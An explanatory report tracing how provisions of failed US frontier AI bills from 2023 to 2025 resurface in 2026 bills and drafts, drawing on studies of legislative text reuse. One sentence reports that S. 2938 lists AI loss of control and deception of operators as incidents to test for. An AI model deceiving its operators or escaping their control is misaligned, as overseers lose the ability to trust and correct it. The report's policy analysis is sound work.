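# Reuse of Failed Federal Frontier AI Bill Provisions in Later Laws and Proposals

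## The failed bills and their four main provisions

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Between 2023 and 2025, members of the United States Congress proposed overseeing these models through government licensing, mandatory testing before release, a system for reporting accidents, and a permanent legal basis for the federal office that tests AI. None of the bills containing these proposals became law, but similar provisions appear in later state laws, presidential actions, defense bills and the federal drafts of 2026. The later drafters may have taken them from the failed bills or arrived at similar rules independently. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires knowing what each bill contained and how far it got.

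### How a bill dies

A Congress lasts two years and begins on 3 January of an odd-numbered year, the date set by the 20th Amendment. A bill has to pass the House and the Senate in identical form within a single Congress. If it does not become law, it expires and the next Congress will not take it up, as the Library of Congress explains in *Tip of the Congressional Iceberg Redux* (2020). The Office of Senator Bingaman told constituents in *What happens to bills the Senate has not addressed* (2010) that even bills that had cleared committee but not both chambers were dead unless somebody reintroduced them. A reintroduced bill gets a new number and starts again in committee, even if its text is unchanged.

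*Bills, Resolutions, Nominations, and Treaties* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, gives the final adjournment of a Congress as the deadline for action on a bill. The 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, so every bill from 2023 and 2024 that had not become law by then has failed. The 119th runs until 3 January 2027, so a bill from September 2025 that is still in committee has stalled but not failed. As late as December 2026, a committee can vote on it, and either chamber can attach its text to a larger bill.

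### The eight proposals

The first was a framework for AI legislation, announced on 8 September 2023 by the leaders of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology, chair Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and senior Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri. The framework outlined intended legislation but contained no bill text, so a committee had nothing to vote on. *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (Inside Privacy, 2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of that year. The framework's central idea was to require a license for companies that develop models like GPT-4. *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (WIRED, 2023) described it as a blueprint for future laws that would also influence other bills then before Congress.

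In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island) and Angus King (I-Maine) sent their own outline to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. It covered only extreme risks (biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear) and only the very largest models, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office. It too had no bill text. The senators asked for public comments by 17 May.

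Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (S. 4178) on 18 April with Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn. The bill would have written the US AI Safety Institute into law and directed it to develop voluntary standards, according to the committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI*. It got further than any of the other bills. The committee approved it on 31 July, according to LegiScan's page *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). On 18 December Cantwell reported it to the full Senate, where it expired on the calendar of bills awaiting floor action. The Lobby's page of the same title (2024) still labels the bill "Active", so it helps to check the number of the Congress when looking up old bills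 on tracking sites.

Two 2024 bills dealt with AI incidents. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Secure AI Act (S. 4230) on 1 May. It would have set up a voluntary database of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Tillis Introduce Legislation to Advance Security of Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (2024). The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, where it stayed. In the House, Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9720) on 20 September with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer. The House Science Committee approved it five days later, and Obernolte promised to fight for floor time, as Axios reported in *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024). The bill went no further, according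 to FYI's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024).

Obernolte also introduced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) on 9 September 2024, with Ted Lieu, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren. It would have created a federal center to evaluate AI and research its safety and reliability, which made it the House's nearest equivalent to Cantwell's bill. The same committee approved it by voice vote two days later, and the action history on The Lobby's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) lists no later action. The bill stalled despite its endorsements, which the House Science Committee's page *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists. Among the endorsers were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favored binding safety rules.

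On 19 December 2024, with fifteen days of the Congress left, the Romney group introduced its outline as a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 5616). Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined the other four as a sponsor. The bill would have given a new office in the Commerce Department the power to review frontier models and block their release. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee that day, and Congress Docket's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) shows no further action. A bill introduced that late has practically no chance of passing, so S. 5616 seems clearly meant for others to reuse. According to the Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Romney, who was about to leave the Senate, hoped it would be a starting point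 for Congress and the incoming administration.

Hawley and Blumenthal returned on 29 September 2025 with the text of a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing program at the Energy Department. Developers that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*. Blackburn, who sits on the Commerce Committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) said that her influence might be enough to get the bill considered, but that industry opposition might still stop it. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

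### The four provisions

A licensing rule forbids an activity until a public authority permits it. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework, published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, would require developers to register with an independent oversight body. To be licensed, they would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. Later bills addressed testing and incident reporting separately. Neither of the two later Senate bills on testing would create a full licensing system. S. 5616 would let an official prohibit a release after review, with a presumption of approval, and S. 2938 would allow a release only if the developer participated in testing, but would not require a passing result.

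Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities before its developer releases it. AGORA's copy of the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) defines "deploy" as giving anyone access to a model outside the developer's custody, whether by sale or by open-source publication. A company that used a powerful model only internally would not have deployed it, so the duty to test it would not yet apply.

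In incident reporting, developers or others tell a public body, voluntarily or under a legal duty, that something has gone wrong with an AI system. Both incident bills of 2024 concerned voluntary reporting. Warner and Tillis proposed a voluntary database. Ross's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) would, according to its official summary, direct an agency to "study the need for voluntary reporting" and to update the national database of software vulnerabilities. S. 2938 lists more serious "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control over a system and deception of its operators, but the list only determines what the government should test for, and the bill does not require anyone to report such events.

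The last provision would have authorized the AI Safety Institute, which means establishing it and setting its duties by statute. The institute never received that authorization. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023, days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards agency. It was already operating when Cantwell introduced the bill. Senator Ted Cruz tried to remove the provision in committee, as DLA Piper noted in *Major AI legislation advances in Senate*.

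A commerce secretary had set up the institute, so a later one could change it. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), released on 3 June 2025, President Trump's commerce secretary announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center stayed inside NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems (NIST, 2025). Congress did not vote on the institute's creation or its renaming. A law authorizing the institute would have made the change harder, because an executive official cannot repeal a law.

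A compute threshold is also used to determine which models a rule covers. It is an amount of training computation, usually 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), which is the figure in both S. 5616 and S. 2938. S. 5616 also covers data centers with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Running at full capacity, one of these would reach the threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The size of a training run is at best a rough guide to danger, and both bills include a procedure for changing the definition later.

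| Proposal | Which of the four provisions | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | Licensing, with testing and incident reporting as conditions | Outline only |
| Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework, April 2024 | Federal oversight of development and deployment, in outline | Outline only |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 4178, April 2024 | Authorization of the institute | Senate calendar; failed |
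| Secure AI Act, S. 4230, May 2024 | Incident reporting, voluntary | Referred to committee; failed |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act, H.R. 9497, September 2024 | Authorization of a similar center | Approved in committee; failed |
| AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, H.R. 9720, September 2024 | Incident reporting, mainly a study | Approved in committee; failed |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S. 5616, December 2024 | Pre-deployment evaluation, with power to block release | Referred to committee; failed |
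| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, September 2025 | Pre-deployment evaluation, compulsory | Referred to committee; stalled |

### Five grades of connection

A later law can stand in several relations to a failed bill. Take an invented one, the Model Theft Notice Act, which expired in January 2025. It would have required developers to tell the Commerce Department within ten days if anyone stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. From the closest connection to none at all:

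1. The same bill reintroduced: its sponsor files the text again in the next Congress under a new number.
2. Copied wording: a state senator pastes its forty-word definition of theft into a state bill with different penalties.
3. The same mechanism in new words: a federal agency's lawyer reads the bill and writes a ten-day notice rule from scratch.
4. Descent from a common source: the bill and a later state law both adapt a think tank's model statute, and the state's drafters never saw the bill.
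5. No link: a state legislator extends her state's old data-breach law, which happens to have a ten-day deadline.

A later provision reuses a failed bill if its drafter drew on that bill, whether by reintroducing it, copying its wording or rebuilding a mechanism in new words. Similarity that comes from a common source or from coincidence is not reuse. From the finished texts alone, a reader could easily mistake the provision derived from the think tank's work for a copy, and could not tell the agency lawyer's rule from the legislator's.

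AGORA's copy of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, defines "deploy" almost word for word as S. 5616 had nine months earlier, though the two bills share no sponsors. The match covers a whole sentence, so coincidence seems very unlikely. Hawley's staff may have worked from Romney's earlier bill, but the Senate's Office of the Legislative Counsel drafts for members of both parties, and its attorneys could have supplied the sentence twice. Shared numbers are even weaker evidence of borrowing, because Executive Order 14110 had already used 10^26 operations in 2023 and any later drafter could have found the figure there.

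Much of the content of these bills came from earlier sources. Cantwell and her cosponsors drafted parts of S. 4178 from the reports of the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. Romney's group compared the review in S. 5616 to that of CFIUS, the federal committee that screens foreign investment for security risks. *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2023) reports that Blumenthal and Hawley's framework followed hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. A state legislator in 2025 could have drawn similar provisions from the same reports or hearings without reading the federal bills.

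Dates can rule out a connection between a failed bill and a later measure, but they cannot prove one. CAISI does much of the work that Cantwell's bill, S. 4178, would have assigned to the institute, but the institute existed before the bill and so was not created because of it. Different wording does not rule out a connection, because a drafter who studies a failed bill may reword it to avoid whatever made it fail.

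The surest evidence of reuse comes from drafters and sponsors who name their source. Hassan's office stated that her group had developed S. 5616 from its earlier framework. When Lieu and Obernolte included Ross's incident bill in a larger package in April 2026, her office's *Ross Bill Included in Bipartisan Proposal to Advance American Leadership in AI* identified the 2024 version by name as the measure's source.

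## What large studies of lawmaking show about failed bills

Few sponsors name a source as plainly as Ross's office did, so political scientists have compared the texts of thousands of bills to find borrowed provisions. Their counts suggest that roughly 1.5 to 9 percent of failed bills supply part of a law, depending on what counts as absorption and how far the bill got. Large laws, however, can consist mostly of provisions that also appeared in failed bills.

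### Bills that pass inside other bills

*The Landscape of Lawmaking* (2024) uses the term "legislative hitchhiker" for a proposal that first appears in one bill and is later incorporated by Congress into another. The political scientists Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson give an early example in LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* (2018). Abraham Ribicoff, then a junior senator, introduced a motor vehicle safety bill that the Senate Commerce Committee did not advance. Early the next year, the committee's chairman, Warren Magnuson, put much of Ribicoff's language into his own bill, which became the traffic safety law of 1966.

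Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, argue that members of Congress pass bills inside other bills because floor time is scarce and procedure gets in the way. For instance, the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House, so a senator's revenue bill can only pass inside a House bill. They searched two decades of legislation for complete bills that became law this way ("hitchhikers"), and their LegBranch summary puts these at about half of all bills that become law.

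The one-half figure is a share of successful bills, which are a small fraction of those introduced. Members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical Congress, and about 300 become law. If those 300 passed on their own and an equal number became law as parts of other bills, then about 300 of the remaining 9,700 bills, or 3 percent, were enacted that way. If the 300 already include bills enacted as parts of others, the figure drops to about 150, or 1.5 percent.

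Bills that get further are more likely to become law. In the 115th Congress (2017–2018), according to the Center for Effective Lawmaking (2024), 24 percent of the Senate bills that received action beyond committee became law on their own, and 7 percent became law as part of other legislation. Another 20 percent passed the Senate without becoming law, and 49 percent died in the Senate. Excluding the bills that became law on their own, 7 of every 76, or about 9 percent, became law as part of other legislation. Cantwell's S. 4178 reached the Senate calendar, so it belongs with the bills that moved beyond committee. The Warner-Tillis and Romney bills never left committee, so the lower figure suits them better.

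The odds may have improved since. *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, by Volden, Wiseman and colleagues, examined thirty years of laws and found that more bills now become law as part of other measures than on their own, with large differences between policy areas. It also found that the members who are good at passing their own bills are the ones who get bills included in other members' legislation.

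These rates depend on how much of a bill must become law for the bill to count as enacted. GovTrack, a website that follows legislation, treats a bill as enacted through another when about a third of its provisions end up in law, according to Free Government Information's *How a complex network of bills becomes a law*. By that rule, a ten-section bill that contributed only its two best sections would count as a failure. Casas and his coauthors used a stricter test, counting a bill only if all of it was enacted within a single Congress. Their figures would leave out a state law or a 2026 federal draft that drew on a 2024 bill.

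### Counting by section

In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) compared a smaller unit, the individual section. They looked for shared "policy ideas", which they define as statutory language that gives somebody legal authority or a legal duty. Their data were all 28,891 published versions of the 11,081 bills of the 111th Congress (2009–2010).

The analysis began with the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. Of its 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills from the same Congress (the paper's closing discussion says 232). Only four of those bills became law. About a quarter had Republican sponsors, although no Republican voted for the act. However, the bills with the most matches were four earlier versions of the same health reform from the committees and leaders working on it, so a good part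 of the overlap is between versions of one reform.

One of the smaller matches more closely resembles the AI bills' situation. Senator Jeff Merkley's S. 1244, which never got out of committee, would have required employers to give nursing mothers break time and a private place to express milk. The act contains nearly the same wording. Representative Carolyn Maloney had introduced an identical House bill, and she confirmed on her website that she and Merkley had got the provision into the law.

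In the 111th Congress, Wilkerson and colleagues found 2,474 shared ideas linking 779 introduced bills to 136 later laws. Those 779 bills are 7 percent of all the bills in the data, a rough estimate of the share that were partly absorbed into later laws. The study excluded subjects such as tariffs and public lands, where nearly identical bills are routine, but some of the remaining matches are false. The matches are concentrated in a few large laws. The Affordable Care Act accounts for 493 and Dodd-Frank, the 2010 law on financial regulation, for 266, together 31 percent of the total. Two large defense authorization acts come next. A failed bill's chances of being reused therefore seem to depend a good deal on whether Congress passes a very large law on a related subject soon afterwards.

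### How local alignment finds shared text

The method is a kind of plagiarism detection. Wilkerson and colleagues used the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which geneticists use to find similar stretches in two DNA sequences. It is a "local" method, meaning that it looks for the best-matching passage and ignores the rest, so two sections can match even if half of each is different. The procedure has four steps:

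1. Divide every bill into sections. The 111th Congress produced 119,704 distinct ones, or 7.2 billion possible pairs.
2. Discard pairs with little in common. The authors kept a pair only if it shared at least five sequences of ten words, ignoring sequences so common that they occurred more than 100 times. This left 1.6 million pairs.
3. Score the best-matching passage in each remaining pair. A matching character earns 2 points and a mismatched one loses 1. Where one text has extra words, opening the gap costs 5 points and each character in it costs another half point.
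4. Keep the passages that score above 1,046, contain a legal operator such as "shall" or "may", and do not look like boilerplate (standard language that recurs in unrelated bills).

For step 3, the computer fills in a grid with a row for each character of one text and a column for each character of the other. Each cell holds the best score of any alignment that ends at that pair of characters, and the computer calculates it from the neighboring cells. A score never falls below zero, so a new alignment can start anywhere. The highest-scoring cell marks the end of the best passage, and the computer traces back to a zero to find the beginning.

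Suppose an invented bill, the Model Theft Notice Act, contained the clause "a developer shall report any theft of model weights within ten days", and a later bill contained "a developer shall promptly report any theft of model weights within two days". Spaces count as characters.

| Part of the alignment | Characters | Points |
|---|---|---|
| "a developer shall" and the space after it | 18 match | +36 |
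| "promptly" and a space, in the later bill only | gap of 9 | −9.5 |
| "report any theft of model weights within" and a space | 41 match | +82 |
| "ten" against "two" | 1 match, 2 mismatches | 0 |
| a space and "days" | 5 match | +10 |
| Total | | 118.5 |

A human reader would call this the same rule with a shorter deadline. The study's procedure would have rejected the pair at step 2, because the longest identical run is only seven words. The pair would also have scored far too low at step 4. Reaching 1,046 points takes at least 523 matching characters, or about eighty or ninety words, so the procedure would probably miss a single shared sentence of ordinary length, such as the definition of "deploy" in S. 5616 and S. 2938.

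Boilerplate, by contrast, can score high even when neither bill borrowed from the other. Two bills on unrelated subjects might both contain the definition "the term state means each of the several states the district of columbia and any territory or possession of the united states". Its 125 identical characters score 250, more than twice as much as the real borrowing. Five such definitions in a row would pass the threshold. AI bills have long sections of definitions, and a drafter can copy those from existing law without looking at any other AI bill.

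Text matching can miss reused provisions that have been paraphrased. If the later drafter had written "any company that loses its parameters to a thief must notify the department within ten days", the duty and the deadline would be the same as in the invented act, but the best-matching passage would be "within ten days" with the space before it, which would score 32.

To check how often the scores were wrong, the authors and an assistant read 3,400 of the stronger alignments with the Affordable Care Act. Only about 16 percent contained a shared policy idea, and the largest category was boilerplate. After software filtered out the boilerplate it could recognize, the score threshold caught 97.3 percent of the real matches in the sample, but only 65 percent of what it caught was real. The authors then improved the filter but still warn that false matches are a concern. The 97.3 percent figure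 also doesn't account for provisions rewritten from scratch, because the sample consisted entirely of passages that already shared text.

### Shared text and influence

Matching text does not prove reuse, and Wilkerson and colleagues write that their methods "cannot establish causality". Most laws spend months or years in public as bills, and other members can copy from them during that time. They chose the Affordable Care Act partly because its bill, H.R. 3590, had almost no history. It was a six-page measure on mortgages for service members until the Senate replaced its contents with the health reform, so matching text in earlier bills was unlikely to have come from it. For the 111th Congress as a whole, they compared laws only with bills introduced before enactment, which they acknowledge does not remove the problem. For particular cases, they relied on outside evidence, such as Maloney's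 statement.

Comparisons between states have the same problem. Linder et al.'s *Text as Policy* uses text reuse to measure how similar the policies in state bills are, which doesn't require establishing who copied whom. Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a search tool for state bills, matched a 2015 Wisconsin abortion bill almost perfectly with a 2012 Louisiana one. Most of the differences were misspellings or changes of format, such as "16" for "sixteen". A match that close is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but both bills could have drawn on a common source.

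A failed bill can influence a law without supplying any of its text, by changing what negotiators ask for. Measures that credit members when their bills end up inside other laws can miss this influence. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, published a related criticism that such measures, including one by Eatough and Preece, still overlook the members who decide what goes into a large package.

Tracing enacted laws back to earlier bills also selects for success, because it covers only provisions that passed. The 7 percent figure partly avoids this bias because its denominator is every bill introduced. Gelman (2024) studied the failures directly in *The Deaths of Ideas in Congress*. He writes that by far the most common outcome is that members propose an idea, Congress does nothing with it, and eventually nobody introduces it again.

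*The (Sometimes Untraceable) Origins of Policy Ideas in Congress*, an earlier project by Gelman, traced each provision of seven landmark laws back to its first version in Congress. He found no typical process. Ideas that stayed on the agenda usually remained there for only a few years before enactment. About 15 percent of the provisions were added so late that he could not identify a sponsor, so even a complete set of bill texts would not show where every part of a major law came from.

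### From debate in Congress to state law

If a state legislator follows a debate in Congress and then writes a law in her own words, text matching cannot detect the influence. In *Top-Down Federalism*, McCann, Shipan and Volden (2015) tested for this kind of influence by examining whether hearings and bills in Congress made states more likely to restrict smoking between 1975 and 2000, when Congress debated tobacco often but passed few laws on it.

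In theory, a burst of activity in Congress could make states either more or less likely to legislate. State legislators can see from it that an issue is prominent and perhaps popular, and it gives them policies to choose from. But they could also decide to leave a difficult subject to the federal government.

A study of state smoking restrictions combined 403 bills and 98 days of hearings on tobacco and health into a yearly index of federal activity. For each state that had not yet adopted a restriction, it then estimated whether federal activity in one year changed the odds of adoption in the next. By 2000, forty states had restricted smoking in government buildings and thirty-two had done so in restaurants.

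Across all states, the estimated effect was not distinguishable from zero for either government buildings (0.117, standard error 0.095) or restaurants (−0.018, standard error 0.096). State adoption was, however, associated with federal activity in the same year. The paper's explanation is that Congress and the states were reacting to the same concerns, which is the common-source problem on a national scale.

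The effect of federal activity on states varied with how professional their legislatures were. Professionalism was scored by comparing a legislature's pay, staff and days in session with those of Congress, which would score 1. The average state scored about 0.2. For government buildings, one more unit of federal activity (roughly four extra Senate bills or one extra four-day hearing) changed the log-odds of adoption by −0.098 + 0.995 × professionalism. For a legislature scoring 0.5, that is about 0.40, which raises the odds by about half (e^0.40 ≈ 1.49). This would raise the chance of adoption in a given year from the average of 5.7 percent to about 8.3 percent.

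In the least professional legislatures, a unit of federal activity lowered the odds of a restaurant restriction by about 30 percent, perhaps because those states were waiting for Congress. In states where about a fifth of lobbyists worked for health organizations, a unit of federal activity raised the odds of a restriction by about 40 percent for government buildings and 30 percent for restaurants.

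The evidence for these differences is moderate. For government buildings, the interaction with professionalism is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the interaction with lobbyists is not significant even at that level. The index also combines hearings with bills, so it cannot be used to separate the added effect of a failed bill from that of a hearing on the same subject. McCann and colleagues consider a shared outside stimulus the most plausible rival explanation. They address it with the one-year lag and a control for federal activity in the current year, but would like to see further work on the question. They did not investigate whether states learned from Congress, imitated it or acted because they expected a federal law.

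### Why frontier AI bills may be different

A typical failed bill has a small chance of entering federal law through another bill and no measurable effect on the average state. Those results come from thousands of bills on every subject and from one long campaign against smoking. Only a handful of frontier AI bills have been introduced in about two years, too few to test a rate of 3 or 7 percent.

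Because there are so few bills, each one could be more useful. A legislative aide with a month to write a rule on dangerous AI models has only a few federal texts to consult, while an aide working on health insurance has hundreds. But few bills also means few sponsors to reintroduce an idea, and according to Gelman, an idea dies when members stop introducing it. Romney left the Senate two weeks after introducing S. 5616.

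Frontier AI also changes quickly. Gelman found that most surviving ideas reappear within a few years, and the 2024 bills are still within that period, but their technical definitions can go out of date sooner. A drafter in 2026 who liked the mechanism of a 2024 bill would have good reason to rewrite it, and the alignment method would miss the borrowing. A low count of matching text would therefore be weak evidence against reuse of these bills.

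The smoking study suggests that failed federal AI bills have the best chance of influencing law in the states. McCann and colleagues expect similar results in prominent fields where Congress is active but passes little, states pass many laws, and people disagree about what works. They name California's legislature as an example of a professionalized one. They chose smoking because it was simple enough for any legislature to handle, which is hardly true of testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. On a harder subject, even well-staffed legislatures might depend more on federal drafts or turn to outside experts who had already advised Congress. McCann and colleagues acknowledge that the influence may also have started in the states, citing earlier research in which a few states acted first, Congress then took up the debate, and the remaining states followed.

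## Sponsorship and committee records on authorizing the AI Safety Institute

The authorization of the AI Safety Institute is the easiest provision to trace from a failed bill to a later one, because its sponsors in both chambers introduced it again. In the Senate, the four original sponsors of Cantwell's S. 4178 introduced a revised version in February 2026. In the House, Jay Obernolte, who had led H.R. 9497 in 2024, put a similar section into a large draft bill in June 2026 and into a smaller bill later that month. Comparing the texts shows what the sponsors kept and where the House drafters borrowed from the Senate.

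### The Senate bill returns

S. 4178 had wide support when the Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024. The committee's announcement, *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, gives no vote count but reports that on the Monday before the vote, more than 45 technology organizations, companies and AI safety groups urged Congress to pass the bill. By December, it had nine sponsors, including Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* reported that supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz, pushed back.

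Cruz now chairs the Commerce Committee, and Cantwell is its senior Democrat. The new version is S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Young introduced it on 26 February with Cantwell, Blackburn and Hickenlooper. These are the same four original sponsors, now with a Republican as the lead. The sponsors called the bill a reintroduction. One heading in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* still uses the name "AI Safety Institute", more than eight months after the Commerce Department dropped it. The only later action listed in The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) is a star print, a corrected reprint of the bill.

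S. 3952 follows the committee's July 2024 rewrite of the failed bill, not the text Cantwell introduced that April. The committee retitled the section on testbeds (facilities for running repeatable tests) and added a section on reimbursing the national laboratories for their help, and S. 3952 includes both headings. The committee also wrote criteria for identifying institute users controlled by certain foreign governments, and S. 3952 has the same clause with the institute's new name.

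### What changed with the name

*Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, attributed the changes partly to President Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the institute. Influence therefore also ran from the executive branch to the bill.

The revision went further than the name. Several passages about safety or harm in the April 2024 text now concern security or reliability. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and blue-teaming means helping its owners defend it.)

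| Subject | S. 4178 as introduced, 2024 | S. 3952, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | For "safe development, deployment, and use" | For "secure development, deployment, and use" |
| Red-teaming | Adversarial testing to find risks, flaws and vulnerabilities, such as harmful outputs | Adversarial testing, with no purpose given |
| Blue-teaming | Work with industry on "risks and negative impacts" | Work with industry on reliability |
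| Incidents | Tools for agencies to track incidents in which AI caused harm | A toolkit for responding to cybersecurity incidents |

The first duty listed in the 2024 bill was research on measuring the safety, security, interpretability and privacy of AI models. S. 3952 has no equivalent item. Its 17 functions include examining safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which the 2024 bill covered only in its section on testbeds. S. 3952 also adds items that have little to do with dangerous models, such as a list of occupations that need more training and a study of how the government could use AI against fraud.

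The center would therefore do less about harm from AI in general and at least as much about weapons and cyberattacks. For frontier models, this is a smaller change than the new name suggests, although the loss of incident tracking matters.

The renaming doesn't explain all of the move toward security, which had begun in committee in July 2024, when Cantwell was still chair. The original bill would have offered companies a program to test their models for qualities including accuracy, efficacy and bias, and to identify situations in which the models could pose risks. The committee kept the program and extended it to AI agents and robots but deleted the list of what to test for. Elsewhere in the section, it replaced "risk assessments" with "security or vulnerability risk assessments". Some of the changes in the table may also date from that rewrite.

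The committee also put the Commerce and Energy departments jointly in charge of the testbeds, which Commerce would have led under the original, and set the program to end after seven years. It kept the priorities of offensive cyber capabilities, software vulnerabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

In both versions, the institute would work with information that is public or that companies volunteer, and would help develop voluntary standards. It would gain no new enforcement authority and could not compel a company to do anything. Neither version's section on the institute specifies a dollar amount.

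The 2024 text gave the institute its own director and raised the number of technical experts that NIST could hire outside the usual federal process from 15 to 30. S. 3952 instead assigns the center's work to NIST's director and covers expert hiring in a separate section.

### The House bills

The House bill, H.R. 9497, would have amended a different statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It would have added a section 5304 creating a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability that would expire after six years, and it authorized $10 million for fiscal year 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee* reports that the House Science Committee amended the bill before approving it. The vote was by voice, so there is no record of how each member voted.

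On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft. It would give CAISI more money and more duties than any earlier bill. The center would license private auditors called independent verification organizations, review their reports on AI developers and refer violations to the Attorney General. It could charge the auditors and the largest developers fees to help pay for this work.

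The draft would also preempt certain state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Ted Lieu cosponsored H.R. 9497 in 2024, but the House Democrats' AI commission, which he co-chairs, rejected the new draft. The commission said the document "does not meet the enormity of the moment" but did not single out the section on CAISI.

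On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a separate Obernolte bill to write the center into law without the rest of the package, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The text prepared for that meeting, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), renames the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the acronym. The text includes no auditor licensing or fees, and it denies the center any regulatory authority.

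| Text | Name of the body | Money authorized | Experts hired outside the usual process | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4178 as introduced, April 2024 | AI Safety Institute | No sum | Up to 30 | No end date |
| H.R. 9497 as introduced, September 2024 | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | $10 million for 2025 | Existing limit of 15 | 6 years |
| S. 3952, February 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No sum | Expanded in a separate section | No end date |
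| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | No limit | 3 years |
| House committee bill, June 2026 | Center for AI Security and Innovation | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Up to 15 | 5 years |

### Where the House drafters got their wording

The discussion draft combines the two lines. It takes its structure from the 2024 House bill, adding a section with the same number to the same statute and requiring a similar annual report on the center's budget and its "goals, priorities, and metrics". It also repeats a rule that no government may use the information companies share with the center to regulate those companies.

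Most of the draft's 27 duties, lettered (A) to (AA), come from the Senate bill, S. 3952. Items (F) to (V) cover all 17 of that bill's functions in the same order, with one split in two and two others merged. Item (W) is a slightly expanded version of the bill's mission statement. H.R. 9497 has no comparable list.

The small details shared by S. 3952 and the House draft make coincidence practically impossible. Both texts have the center "Developing, and curating, in consultation with the Secretary of Labor" a list of occupations, with the same unnecessary comma after the first word. Two drafters are also unlikely to have separately thought of giving such a strange task to an office that tests AI models. Many of the differences are stylistic, such as "utilizing" for "using" throughout. Others are corrections. S. 3952 wrongly calls the government's cybersecurity agency the "Cybersecurity and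 Information Security Agency", and the House draft has the right name.

The grammar of the draft's list of duties changes where the House and Senate texts were joined. The first five duties begin with verbs such as "Conduct" and "Monitor", which fit the House's introductory words, "The Director shall carry out the following". From item (F) on, the duties begin with "Supporting" or "Developing", which fit the Senate's introduction but not the House's.

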